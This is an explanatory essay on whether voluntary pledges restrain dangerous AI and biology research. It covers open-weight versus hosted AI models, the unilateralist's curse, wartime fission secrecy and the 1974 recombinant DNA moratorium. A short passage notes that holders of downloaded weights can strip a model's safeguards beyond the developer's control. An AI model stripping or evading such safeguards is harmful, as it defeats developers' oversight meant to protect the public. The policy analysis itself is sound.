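# Whether voluntary scientist pledges can restrain dangerous AI and biology research when researchers elsewhere have the same tools

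## What a scientists' pledge is, and why non-signatories matter

A scientists' pledge is a public, legally non-binding promise by researchers or developers to limit their own work. It may cover running an experiment, publishing a result or sharing a tool. A moratorium is a pledge to stop a specific kind of work for a set time or until some condition is met. In 1974, for example, American microbiologists held off on recombinant DNA research until they could discuss its safety together. Starting in 1939, physicists had tried to withhold their results on nuclear fission, and by 2026 the same idea had been applied to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

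Every pledge has non-signatories, meaning researchers, laboratories, companies or countries that could do the work but have not joined. They may not be hostile or even know about the pledge. Whether they can get the tools sometimes depends on a chokepoint, an input that everyone doing the work must get from a few suppliers, who can refuse to provide it. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) suggests creating a chokepoint for DNA synthesis. A few closely monitored companies would make DNA to order, and nobody could simply buy a synthesis machine. The approach would fail for his imaginary atomic bomb that needs only glass, metal and a battery, because these are too widely available for any supplier to withhold.

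### Pledges, funders' conditions, laws and treaties

A pledge works differently from a ban, though people often speak of them as the same thing. A scientist who breaks a pledge may lose the respect of colleagues but usually faces no other penalty. A funder's condition is slightly stronger. The researcher accepts a limit in return for a grant, and the funder can withdraw the money, but a laboratory with other funding can ignore the condition. A law binds everyone in a territory, whether or not they agreed to it, and carries penalties, but it doesn't apply outside that territory.

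The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) defines a treaty as a written agreement between states under international law. It calls a state that is not a party to a treaty a "third State", so the problem of non-signatories exists for treaties too. A good treaty adds a way to check compliance. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compared five international security arrangements and found the strongest powers in those that allowed inspectors to visit. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear facilities and reports violations to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions. The Biological Weapons Convention is legally binding but has no formal inspection process, and the Soviet Union, a party to it, ran a secret weapons programme until defectors exposed it. Without inspections, the other parties were about as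 well informed as the signers of a pledge would have been.

### Hosted models and downloaded models

In AI, the number of people able to do a given piece of work depends heavily on how developers release their models. A model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how it turns an input into an output. A developer can keep the weights on its own servers and offer paid or free remote access through an API, which lets a customer's software send requests and receive answers. The developer can monitor this traffic and refuse it. Alternatively, the developer can publish the weights as files, creating an open-weight model that anyone can download and run beyond the developer's later control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes seven levels of access, from models that outsiders cannot use at all, through chat applications and APIs, to releases of weights, code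 and data without restrictions on use.

Two techniques, fine-tuning and distillation, let people build on a model that somebody else paid for. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset, to change or add abilities. Some developers permit it through their API, under their own supervision, and anyone with the weights can do it alone. Distillation is training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model, so access to an API can be enough. Both matter because few non-signatories can afford to train a leading model from scratch, which costs hundreds of millions of dollars according to the *International AI Safety Report*.

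A company that hosts its model can monitor use, limit the rate of requests, cut off a customer, improve the safeguards for everyone at once or shut the model down. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that once someone downloads a model, the developer can do none of these things to that copy. The new holder can retrain it, remove its safeguards and pass it on without the developer knowing. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) therefore treats open-weight release as irreversible and focuses on what developers do beforehand.

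After a model is released, hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can still take it down, which makes it harder for casual users to get. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) counts these sites, along with the businesses that deploy the models, as the main remaining means of control. But everyone who downloaded the model still has a copy and can post it again.

API access can also be recalled only partly. Switching off an account stops new requests, but it doesn't affect a model that the customer has already distilled from earlier answers, and it doesn't help if someone has stolen the weights. (According to the *International AI Safety Report*, no confirmed, publicly documented theft was known as of December 2025.) Still, a company that hosts its model can join a pledge late and withdraw a dangerous ability from its customers, while one that has published the weights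 can make promises only about its next model. That next model matters soon, because open-weight models tend to trail the frontier by only several months, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*.

### A worked example

Suppose that n groups outside a pledge can do some piece of work, and that each has a 10% chance of doing it in any given year, independently of the rest. The chance that one particular group refrains for a year is 0.9. The chance that all of them refrain is 0.9 multiplied by itself n times, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is

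$$1 - 0.9^n.$$

The chance that somebody does the work in a given year is 41% with 5 groups and 99.5% with 50. If that chance stays the same every year, the average wait in years is one divided by the chance, counting the year in which the work is done.

| Groups outside | Yearly chance for each | Yearly chance that at least one does the work | Average wait | Chance that nobody has done it after five years |
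|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10% | 99.5% | 1.0 years | practically zero |
| 5 | 10% | 41% | 2.4 years | 7% |
| 5 | 5% | 23% | 4.4 years | 28% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10 years | 59% |

A pledge that persuades 45 of 50 groups to stop would be very successful by ordinary standards, but it would lengthen the average wait before any group goes ahead only from about 1 year to 2.4. After five years, the chance that at least one of the remaining 5 has gone ahead is still more than 90%, so the pledge would delay the research but would be unlikely to prevent it.

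In the 5% row, there are still 5 groups outside the pledge, but something has halved each one's chance. It could be a norm, if journals refuse the papers and good students avoid the laboratory, or a chokepoint, if suppliers turn down the orders. Halving the chance does about as much as persuading half of the holdouts to sign, with the advantage that the holdouts don't have to agree to it.

The figures depend on assumptions that real cases break, most importantly that the groups succeed or fail independently. At the opposite extreme, one shared obstacle holds everyone back, and all the groups get past it in the same year or not at all. The yearly chance of success is then 10% whether there are 50 groups or 5, so the pledge causes no delay. Real cases probably fall between these extremes, since researchers read the same papers and buy the same machines. Groups also react to each other. A rival's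 pledge may shame a laboratory into caution, or it may encourage the laboratory to press ahead with less competition.

The example also assumes that signers keep their word, that each group's chance stays constant, and that no new groups appear. The last two assumptions are doubtful where tools are getting cheaper. If the number of groups outside the pledge grows from 5 to 10, the overall yearly chance rises from 41% to 65%, and the pledge loses much of its effect even if every signer keeps it.

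### The unilateralist's curse

A group outside the pledge can go ahead with work that many of its peers think dangerous even if greed and rivalry play no part, as Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) show in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. They imagine N agents who all care only about the common good, each able to carry out some initiative alone. Nobody knows the initiative's true value, V\*. Each agent's estimate equals V\* plus an independent random error, and the agent acts if the estimate is positive.

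Now let V\* be negative, so that the initiative does harm. A given agent mistakes it for a good idea with probability p = 1 − F(−V\*), where F(x) is the probability that an error is no larger than x. The chance that at least one of the N agents makes this mistake is

$$1 - (1 - p)^N,$$

which is the formula of the worked example again, with an honest misjudgement in the place of the 10%. If the errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and V\* is −1, each agent is wrong about 16% of the time. With four agents the chance that somebody acts is already about half.

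The group's average estimate tends to be close to the truth, and gets closer as the group grows. But the agent with the highest estimate decides the outcome, and the highest estimate tends to rise further above the truth as agents are added. Bostrom and colleagues compare this with auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who most overvalued the goods. One of their historical examples is the hydrogen bomb. Only four governments are thought to have known its mechanism until the late 1970s, and each had decided to keep it secret. Then the staff of a magazine, *The Progressive*, worked out the mechanism and published it, because they judged that the benefit of ending nuclear secrecy outweighed the help that publication would give to countries seeking the weapon.

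An agent who understands the problem can correct for it by requiring a higher estimate of the work's value before acting. If the true value, V\*, comes from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 1, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that each of two agents should act only if their estimate exceeds 0.54, and each of four only if it exceeds 1. Few people will make this calculation in practice. Their more practical suggestion is that individuals defer to the group, by a vote or some other joint procedure, and they cite the 1974 moratorium as a case in which scientists did so. Deferring to national law helps less than it seems, because the same problem arises between countries, and the country most optimistic about the work is the most likely to allow it.

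A pledge is an attempt at this kind of deference, but under the model it may be weak because the agents with the highest estimates are the least inclined to sign. The worked example ignored this by giving all 50 groups the same 10% chance. Suppose instead that the 45 signers were cautious and had only a 1% chance each before signing, while the 5 who stay out have 10% each. The pledge then lowers the yearly chance from 62% to 41% and lengthens the average wait from 1.6 years to 2.4. That is a delay of about ten months, compared with seventeen in the original example.

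A serious objection to the whole argument is that people who acted alone against their peers have often been right. Bostrom and colleagues raise it themselves, citing Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most of those with access would presumably have voted against it. They admit that history does not clearly favour conformity, and *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, starts from that admission. Bostrom and colleagues reply that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that scholars of past ages were far too deferential, so a push towards independence did good then that it may not do now. I find this reply only half convincing as history, but that hardly matters for pledges, because the formula applies whenever the work really is harmful and several groups can do it, whether or not mavericks are usually right.

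### Dangers from one actor and dangers that add up

How much a non-signatory matters also depends on the kind of harm. Bostrom separates technologies that could let an individual or small group cause mass destruction ("easy nukes") from those where many actors each do slight damage that adds up to a disaster ("worse global warming"). With the first kind, a single occurrence may be enough to cause disaster. The same is true of releasing dangerous knowledge. *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* warns that a single well-meaning scientist is enough to make such knowledge irretrievable.

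In the worked example, the pledge does far more good against dangers that add up with each instance of the work. Fifty groups, each with a 10% chance of doing the work in a given year, will produce an average of five instances a year, while five such groups will produce an average of one every two years. If each instance carries a small, separate risk of a laboratory accident, the pledge has removed nine-tenths of that risk, even though it has delayed the first instance by only seventeen months. The same pledge can therefore be very effective against one danger but nearly useless against another, and much dangerous research involves both kinds.

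The number of groups that can repeat a piece of research depends on what the work requires as well as on who knows the method. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* contrasts nuclear weapons, which only a state or a similar organization can build even with perfect knowledge, with a flaw in banking software, which one person can exploit. Biological work falls at different points between the two, depending on the money, time, equipment and hands-on skill it takes.

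### What a pledge might do, and how to tell

A pledge might prevent the work, delay it, or prepare the way for binding rules. Prevention is the hardest, because it requires either that everyone capable of the work joins, now and in the future, or that a chokepoint stops those who don't. Delay is easier and can still be useful. Bostrom argues that even if every bad technology will arrive eventually, it helps "to buy a little time", since protective technologies may then come first. The value of a seventeen-month delay therefore depends on how people use it. Preparing the way for rules is slower. The signers agree on exactly what is dangerous, and a funder, a legislature or a group of states later adopts their wording and adds a penalty.

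To judge which of these a pledge achieved, one has to put the same five questions to every case:

- Who could do the work? This is n before anyone signs.
- Who signed? What counts is how many capable groups are left, and whether the signers were ever likely to go ahead.
- What did the work require, and who controlled that? Here one looks for a chokepoint, which can lower the chances of people who never signed.
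- What did non-signatories do? Their conduct is the best evidence on whether they ignored the pledge, followed it or took advantage of it.
- How much time did the pledge gain?

The last is the hardest to answer, because nobody can observe what would have happened if the scientists had signed nothing. A long quiet period after a pledge may mean that the pledge worked, but it may also mean that the experiment was difficult or that hardly anyone wanted to do it.

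## The attempt to keep nuclear fission research secret, 1939 to 1942

In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, two chemists in Berlin, found that a neutron could split a uranium atom. Physicists soon worked out that each split, or fission, releases a large amount of energy. People could use that energy only if the atom also released neutrons as it split. If it released more than one, the new neutrons could split further atoms, and the resulting chain reaction might drive a power station or a bomb.

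### Szilard's proposal and Joliot's refusal

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, had been thinking about chain reactions since 1933. According to Weart's 1976 history, *Scientists with a secret*, he suggested in 1935 that nuclear physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. Leading British physicists found secrecy alien to science. They also thought his chain reaction would not work, and they were right about the version he had in mind at the time.

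Szilard tried again in New York after he heard about fission. On 2 February 1939 he wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led the main French group in Paris. Their surviving letters and cables show that his approach was tentative. Szilard called his letter a precaution, warned of bombs that would be dangerous "particularly in the hands of certain governments", and promised to cable if the Americans agreed to hold back their results. He sent no cable for eight weeks. Meanwhile Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, wrote to Joliot-Curie about his own fission experiments without mentioning secrecy. Joliot-Curie and his colleagues Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea, and in mid-March they reported in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons.

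The Columbia physicists had just found the same thing. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops marched into what remained of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and Edward Teller, another Hungarian refugee, urged Fermi to hold the papers back. Fermi believed that scientists had a duty to publish, but he went along with the majority and asked the journal to wait. When he heard about the French paper, he thought there was no longer a secret to keep. Szilard disagreed because nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission, and a chain reaction depends on that number.

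On 31 March Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian physicist and a friend of Halban, cabled Paris with a plan. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, so that they could later prove who had made a discovery first, but the journals would not print them until it was safe. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. Many people agreed within days. Niels Bohr, who was visiting from Copenhagen, doubted that the plan would work but supported it. In Britain Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft promised to help and expected *Nature* and the Royal Society to cooperate. A group at the Carnegie Institution in Washington joined, as did John Tate, the editor of the *Physical Review*. The organisers deliberately left out Germany and the Soviet Union.

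Joliot and his colleagues replied on about 5 April that the proposal was very reasonable but came too late, because an American news agency had already reported the Carnegie group's work in February. Szilard answered that the Carnegie paper concerned a different, harmless kind of neutron, and that the group had since promised to cooperate. Joliot wrote in his final cable, "my opinion is to publish now".

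The news report was only part of the reason. Weart also describes Joliot's belief in the international fellowship of scientists and the group's fear that losing credit could cost them the money they needed to develop nuclear power. They expected power stations long before bombs, and they doubted that manuscripts could circulate in four countries without reaching Germany. As far as they knew, the plan came from two refugees on the fringes of the Columbia group. Weart thinks they might have taken it more seriously if it had come from Fermi, Bohr or a leading American.

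In a letter of 19 April, Joliot told Szilard that he accepted the principle of an agreement, but that it could work only if it covered every laboratory able to take up the question. This is the problem of non-signatories, and Joliot himself did not join. But he overestimated how many laboratories were likely to compete. The French experiment needed ingenuity, a strong radioactive source and an interest in chain reactions, and Weart found only one other group doing anything similar at the time, at Columbia. An agreement between the two laboratories might have been enough for a few weeks, but each believed it had many competitors, so neither saw much point in waiting.

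### What followed in Germany and Britain

The French group sent *Nature* a second paper on 7 April, estimating that each fission released three to four neutrons. The journal printed it on 22 April. The true figure is about 2.5, which would still allow a chain reaction, and many physicists now took that possibility seriously. In Germany Georg Joos wrote to the Reich Ministry of Education, and Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote separately to the War Office about possible military uses. The ministry held a first meeting of physicists in Berlin on 29 April. When war broke out in September, the Army Ordnance Office took charge of the work and brought in researchers from several institutes, who became known as the Uranverein, or "Uranium Club". In Britain George Thomson warned the government and began experiments with uranium.

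Weart concludes that Szilard's effort "failed disastrously". The timing suggests that the second French paper prompted these approaches to governments, but it is less clear that silence would have prevented them for long. Hahn had discovered fission in Berlin, the first French paper was already in print, and German physicists had the skill to count the neutrons for themselves. The pledge delayed the Columbia papers by about a month. If it had succeeded, it might have delayed the German programme by some months, though nobody can measure this.

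Joliot's refusal ended the pledge only because the Americans chose to end it. Much as in the unilateralist's curse, the group most in favour of publishing settled the matter for everyone else, but the others could still withhold their own results. Szilard argued that they should, because they would be able to read Joliot's work while he could not read theirs, and he would eventually have to join them. George Pegram, the Columbia dean who had to decide, did not know how many laboratories had already agreed to the pledge. He thought secrecy was hopeless and let the papers appear.

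Szilard wrote to Joliot in July that the "really dangerous questions" had not yet come up, and that physicists might still form a second line of defence. He was right. By the spring of 1939 anyone could read that fission releases neutrons, roughly how many, and that uranium-235, a rare form of uranium, is the one that splits readily. Nobody had yet shown which material would make a reactor work, how a reactor could produce plutonium for a bomb, or how little uranium-235 a bomb would need. Researchers answered all three questions in 1940 but did not publish the answers at the time. A single refusal to keep results secret was therefore enough to make a fact permanently public, but it did not force anyone to publish later findings.

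### Why secrecy worked from 1940

After September 1939 scientists in France, Britain and Germany stopped publishing on fission. Americans, still neutral, kept publishing. In February 1940 Szilard finished a long paper with calculations for a reactor, but he held it back. He also used it to apply pressure. Albert Einstein warned in a letter meant for the White House that the paper would appear unless somebody stopped it. In April Szilard drafted another appeal to Joliot, noting that the Germans were reportedly preventing publication and working in secret.

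The American government had set up an advisory committee on uranium but showed little interest in censorship. At the committee's meeting in late April 1940, an admiral suggested that the scientists impose on themselves whatever secrecy they thought necessary. They were already doing this one paper at a time. In May, Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that uranium-238, the common form of uranium, would turn into a new fissionable element inside a reactor. The element was plutonium, and Turner had unknowingly described the easiest route to a bomb. Szilard persuaded him to delay the paper.

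Then, on 15 June, the *Physical Review* published a report by Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley. They had bombarded uranium with neutrons and produced neptunium, the first step on the route that Turner had predicted. Scientists as far away as Britain protested. A promise to withhold dangerous results is of little use when researchers don't recognize the danger. McMillan and Abelson hadn't seen what their work on new elements had to do with fission, so they had no reason to hold it back.

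Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, was already setting up a better arrangement, in which other people made that judgement. He had proposed a censorship committee at the National Research Council, and he became chairman of its subcommittee on uranium. In *Gregory Breit*, an interview with Weart (1975), he recalled that some people at the meeting were sceptical, and that he said the subcommittee's subject was isotopes to avoid mentioning uranium.

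According to Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official American account of 1945, a journal editor who was unsure about a paper sent it to Breit, who usually circulated it to the other members and told the editor what they had decided. They let harmless papers through. Authors whose papers they withheld could expect eventual publication with the original date and an acknowledgement of their public spirit. This met one of Joliot's objections, that a scientist who waits loses the credit. Szilard had gone further and suggested extra pay for young physicists who gave up publications before they had made their names.

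The scheme was entirely voluntary, and Smyth calls it very successful. It worked partly because Breit did not need to persuade every physicist. Nearly all important American physics papers passed through Tate's office at the *Physical Review*, so a few editors could control publication, though not the research itself. The war mattered at least as much. France was collapsing in June 1940, and Ernest Lawrence, head of the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier but now felt the country was "essentially on a war basis".

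APS News' *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (2024) reports that Glenn Seaborg and his colleagues at Berkeley submitted two papers on the discovery of plutonium in January and March 1941, but the papers did not appear until April 1946. By then Tate had drawn up a list of 18 withheld papers and letters. Richard Tolman, who had led the wartime project's committee on declassification, told Tate that authors and editors had no legal obligation to consult anyone before publishing, but warned that the Espionage Act might apply to the contents.

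By then, though, the secrecy no longer depended on goodwill. The government put the uranium committee under its new National Defense Research Committee in June 1940 and signed a first contract, for $40,000, with Columbia that November. By November 1941 it had approved sixteen projects worth about $300,000. In December 1941 it decided on a much larger effort, which grew into the Manhattan Project, the programme that built the bomb. Most of the physicists who had promised to keep quiet now did secret research for the government.

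Neither Szilard nor Breit asked anyone to stop work. Szilard pressed for faster research as well as secrecy, and his 1939 plan would have shared results among all the cooperating laboratories. The pledge was meant to deny the knowledge to an enemy, whereas later pledges in biology and AI have mostly tried to limit the work itself. Because the signers themselves built the weapon as quickly as they could, the time gained has to be measured as a lead over Germany.

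### The graphite measurements

The strongest claim for the value of this secrecy concerns one number, the measure of how readily graphite absorbs neutrons. Slow neutrons split uranium-235 more readily than fast ones, so a reactor that runs on ordinary uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many. The two main candidates were graphite, a form of carbon, and heavy water, which contains a rare form of hydrogen. Graphite was much easier to get.

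In the spring of 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson measured carbon's neutron absorption and found that it was very low. Szilard asked Fermi to keep the value secret, and Fermi lost his temper. Pegram then made the same request, and Fermi agreed.

Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen made a similar measurement in Heidelberg in January 1941. They packed bricks of the purest graphite that the Siemens company could supply into a sphere, placed a neutron source inside and measured the diffusion length, L, which shows how far neutrons travel before the material absorbs them. From this they calculated the absorption cross section, σₐ, a measure of how likely an atom is to absorb a neutron:

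$$\sigma_a = \frac{1}{3N^2\sigma_s L^2}$$

Here N is the number of atoms in a given volume and σₛ is the scattering cross section, a measure of how likely an atom is to deflect a neutron. A short diffusion length means strong absorption. Bothe found a diffusion length of 36 cm and calculated an absorption of 9.2 millibarns, the unit physicists use for such small quantities. He attributed 1.7 millibarns to impurities, which left 7.5 for carbon itself. Werner Heisenberg, the leading theorist of the German project, had predicted 3. Bothe concluded that carbon was hardly usable.

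On the traditional account, this error had large consequences. *Piles of piles* (2020), a comparison of wartime reactor experiments, gives the correct diffusion length as about 50 cm and says the error made the Germans drop graphite as a moderator. They then depended on heavy water from Norway, and Allied bombers and commandos repeatedly disrupted the supply. Weart suggests that the war might conceivably have gone differently if Fermi had published his value. He adds that the secrecy misled the British too, who followed the French refugees in preferring heavy water and thought carbon an unlikely choice.

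*Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2024) disputes the traditional account. The three researchers recalculated the wartime figures with modern values and found that both sides had used a scattering cross section about a fifth too small, which made every graphite look worse than it was. After this correction, Bothe's graphite still absorbed far more neutrons than the American kinds. The table gives their results, with impurities expressed as the amount of boron, a very strong absorber, that would have the same effect.

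| Material | Absorption as first measured (millibarns) | Corrected absorption (millibarns) | Corrected impurities (parts per million of boron) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens graphite, Germany | 9.2 | 7.7 | 6.6 |
| AGX graphite, United States | 6.7 | 5.5 | 3.4 |
| Speer graphite, United States | 5.5 | 4.5 | 1.9 |
| AGOT graphite, United States | 5.0 | 4.1 | 1.4 |
| Pure carbon, modern value | – | 3.2 | – |

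Bothe's result was therefore correct for the graphite he had, but not for carbon itself. The American advantage came mainly from an unusually pure Pennsylvanian petroleum coke, the raw material for graphite. Siemens had used imported American coke until the supply ended in January 1940, and later had to use worse materials. EPJ H's *Revisiting the failure of Germany’s wartime nuclear program* adds that Fermi also got discouraging results in January 1941, before the Americans found the Pennsylvanian coke.

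If the 1940 value had been published, Bothe would have learned that carbon absorbs few neutrons and that the trouble must lie in impurities, which he had largely ruled out. But German researchers found evidence of impurities anyway. Several months after Bothe's experiment, Wilhelm Hanle in Göttingen found about seven parts per million of boron in Siemens graphite, and the project still stayed with heavy water. Publication could have brought the discovery forward by a year or so, but it could not have supplied the coke needed for purer graphite. Park and colleagues make a good case that the shortage of suitable material mattered more than the missing number.

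A better moderator would also not have been enough for a bomb. Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026) argue in *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* that Germany never started a bomb programme. They put the whole German nuclear budget at about 10 million marks, compared with 2 billion for the V-2 rocket, and estimate that a few plutonium bombs might have been possible only if an intensive effort had begun by about mid-1940. Bothe measured graphite after that cutoff, although had Fermi published in the spring of 1940, his paper would have appeared just before it. Physics Today's *The elusive truth of Farm Hall* summarises the historian Mark Walker's view that German officials and scientists did not expect a bomb in time for the war. Popp and colleagues disagree with Walker about how hard the scientists tried, but in both accounts the graphite result had only a minor effect on the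 outcome.

### Flyorov and the silent journals

Secrecy can also alert the people it is meant to keep from knowing. In 1940 the *Physical Review* published a discovery by the Soviet physicists Georgy Flyorov and Konstantin Petrzhak that uranium atoms sometimes split without being hit by a neutron. In the usual account, Flyorov was serving in the Soviet air force early in 1942 when he visited a university library to see how foreign physicists had responded. He found no response, and no new work on fission from the leading American physicists. He concluded that they were secretly working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge that Soviet physicists resume uranium research, which had largely stopped after the German invasion.

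Flyorov's inference was sound because the silence followed so much publication. In a review of January 1940, a year after the discovery of fission, Turner had cited nearly a hundred papers on the subject. The censorship was also public. TIME reported during the war that the National Academy of Sciences and the National Research Council had announced "voluntary censorship" of scientific publications, and that the *Physical Review* now came out once a month instead of twice. Szilard had drawn a similar conclusion in 1940 from reports of German secrecy, and had used it to argue for American secrecy.

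It is harder to show that the silence changed what the Soviet government did. Soviet agents in London had obtained British documents on the bomb in the autumn of 1941, so Flyorov's letter was not the government's only reason for restarting uranium research in September 1942. Flyorov could tell from the missing papers that the Americans thought a bomb was worth pursuing, but he could not learn their technical results, such as that graphite worked as a moderator or that a reactor could make plutonium.

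Breit's committee might have avoided raising suspicion by letting through enough harmless fission papers to keep the journals looking normal. But by 1942, according to Smyth, so many physicists had gone into war work that the number of papers reaching the committee had fallen almost to zero.

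## The pauses on recombinant DNA in 1974 and bird flu research in 2012

The physicists who kept quiet about fission continued their research. In 1974, a group of American biologists instead explained their worries in public and asked colleagues everywhere not to do certain experiments. Flu researchers made a similar promise in 2012. Writers on science policy often cite both moratoria as successes because nearly everyone who could do the work appears to have stopped. In both cases the leading researchers made the promise themselves, whereas Joliot had believed Szilard's plan was the idea of two outsiders.

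### The Berg letter

By 1973 biologists could cut DNA with enzymes and join pieces from different organisms to make recombinant DNA. To copy it, they usually put it into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that multiplies inside a bacterium. They usually used the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. Some strains of it live in the human gut and swap genes with other bacteria there, so if an altered strain escaped from a laboratory, its new genes might spread. Scientists at a conference that year asked the US National Academy of Sciences to look into the danger, and the Academy chose Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, to lead a committee.

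Berg had already given up his own plan to put DNA from a tumour virus into bacteria. According to Time's *Doomsday*, other scientists were now requesting plasmids for the same type of experiment, and Berg was "really shocked". His committee met in April 1974 and decided to ask for a temporary halt.

Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, a letter to the journal *Science*, asked "scientists throughout the world" to defer two types of experiment:

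- Type 1 was making plasmids that could give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to produce toxins, that those bacteria did not already have. It included new combinations of resistance to medically useful antibiotics.
- Type 2 was joining DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids, or to other DNA that copies itself.

The committee urged researchers to weigh carefully any plans to join ordinary animal DNA to bacterial DNA, since many animal cells share DNA sequences with tumour viruses. It did not ask anyone to stop this work.

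The halt would last until somebody had assessed the hazards or found adequate ways to stop the new molecules from spreading. The committee asked the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to set up an advisory group that would study the hazards and write guidelines. It also called for an international meeting early in 1975. The members admitted that their concern rested on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile experiments might never happen because of the halt.

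The eleven scientists who signed the letter included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had helped invent the technique. The letter also cites unpublished recombinant DNA work by Boyer and two other signers. Several of the people asking for the halt were therefore among those best able to go ahead with the research.

### How the Asilomar meeting matched containment to risk

The international meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* puts attendance at 150 scientists, plus lawyers and others. Most of the scientists were American. The rest came mainly from Western Europe, with small groups from other countries, including the Soviet Union. One of the five organisers, Sydney Brenner, worked for the British Medical Research Council.

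The participants had to decide whether to end the halt and on what terms. Berg later recalled that scientists readily saw the risks of other people's experiments but not of their own, according to Quartz's *The Asilomar genetics conference offers hints for AI ethics*. One speaker warned the participants to expect a public backlash and legislation if they did nothing. They agreed almost unanimously that most of the research should resume behind suitable barriers.

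*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) defined four levels of containment and stated that the strength of containment should match the estimated risk.

| Level | Expected hazard | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Researchers can assess the hazard accurately and expect very little | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
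| Low | New kinds of organism that seem no more harmful than the originals | Entry for laboratory staff only, safety cabinets for work that may throw droplets into the air |
| Moderate | A real chance of significant disease or ecological damage | Gloves, air pressure that keeps air flowing inwards, weakened host organisms |
| High | Possibly severe damage to staff or the public | Air locks, showers, treatment of air and waste, rigorously tested host organisms |

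The organisers then assigned experiments to the levels. Joining DNA from bacteria that exchange genes in nature needed only minimal precautions. Joining DNA from species that do not normally exchange genes needed at least the low level. Most work with animal virus DNA, the subject of the Berg letter's second type, could go ahead at the moderate level with weakened hosts. The participants still ruled out experiments using DNA from highly dangerous disease organisms, experiments using toxin genes, and large-scale cultures that could make harmful products.

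The weakened hosts were the most important new idea. Biologists could build bacterial strains that would die outside the laboratory, so even a careless worker would be unlikely to start an outbreak. Berg and colleagues expected such strains to make the work safer "by many orders of magnitude". The participants agreed to give the improved strains to any researcher who wanted them. Scientists who had never accepted the moratorium could also use them, and had good reason to, because the strains made experiments safer without preventing them.

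Nobody at the meeting could measure the risks. The statement describes the first estimates as "difficult and intuitive", and the organisers proposed starting with strict precautions and relaxing them as knowledge improved.

### How the moratorium became a set of rules

A British government working party published its own report on recombinant DNA in January 1975, a month before Asilomar. In July 1976 the NIH issued guidelines based largely on the Asilomar recommendations. They were a condition of NIH funding, so they did not bind companies using their own money. In Britain, however, health and safety regulations required anyone planning such work from 1978 to notify the authorities, whoever funded it.

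The American arrangement has lasted for half a century. According to NIH (2026), institutions with NIH support must still follow the current guidelines as a condition of award. In August 2026 the agency proposed replacing them with a broader policy, which would cover all biohazards and not only recombinant DNA, according to NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026). The new policy would also be a condition of award, so it would still leave out laboratories with no NIH funding.

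### Why the 1974 moratorium held

The Berg letter drew protests from many scientists, but the National Library of Medicine describes the moratorium as "universally observed". Nobody inspected laboratories to check. The claim is still believable for university biologists, because publishing an experiment that broke the moratorium would have exposed them, and they had little reason to do one they could not publish. The absence of such papers does not show that nobody did the work in secret.

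Few laboratories could do recombinant DNA work in 1974. The technique was about a year old, and newcomers often had to ask an established group for plasmids. That group could ask what the plasmids were for, or refuse to send them. This control was weak, because plasmids multiply with the bacteria that carry them and any recipient could pass them on, but it may have helped the pause hold for a few months.

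Berg later gave another reason, according to Quartz, which was that most researchers in the field then worked in public institutions and so could meet and speak freely. They also depended on public grants. Biologists could see that the NIH was likely to turn the moratorium into rules, and those who ignored it risked trouble with the agency that funded their laboratories. Commercial interests were weaker than they soon became, because the technique had no practical applications yet.

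Researchers also gave up little. About seven months passed between the letter and the Asilomar meeting promised in it. Researchers could do other experiments in the meantime, knowing that their rivals were waiting too. Grady (2012), in *Scientists to Pause Research on Deadly Strain of Bird Flu*, dates the halt from 1974 to 1976, which includes the wait for the NIH guidelines. The moratorium therefore gained between seven months and two years, which its organisers used to write rules before the technique spread to many more laboratories.

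It is hard to say whether the 1974 pause prevented any harm. Berg wrote in 2008 that no major incident had come to light since Asilomar. Containment may explain this, but the experiments may also have been less dangerous than people feared, a possibility the Asilomar statement raised. Biologists kept a promise that was short and required little sacrifice, and nobody had demonstrated the hazard it addressed. Their example is weaker evidence about long promises, or about work that could bring large profits or a military advantage.

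### The Soviet weapons programme

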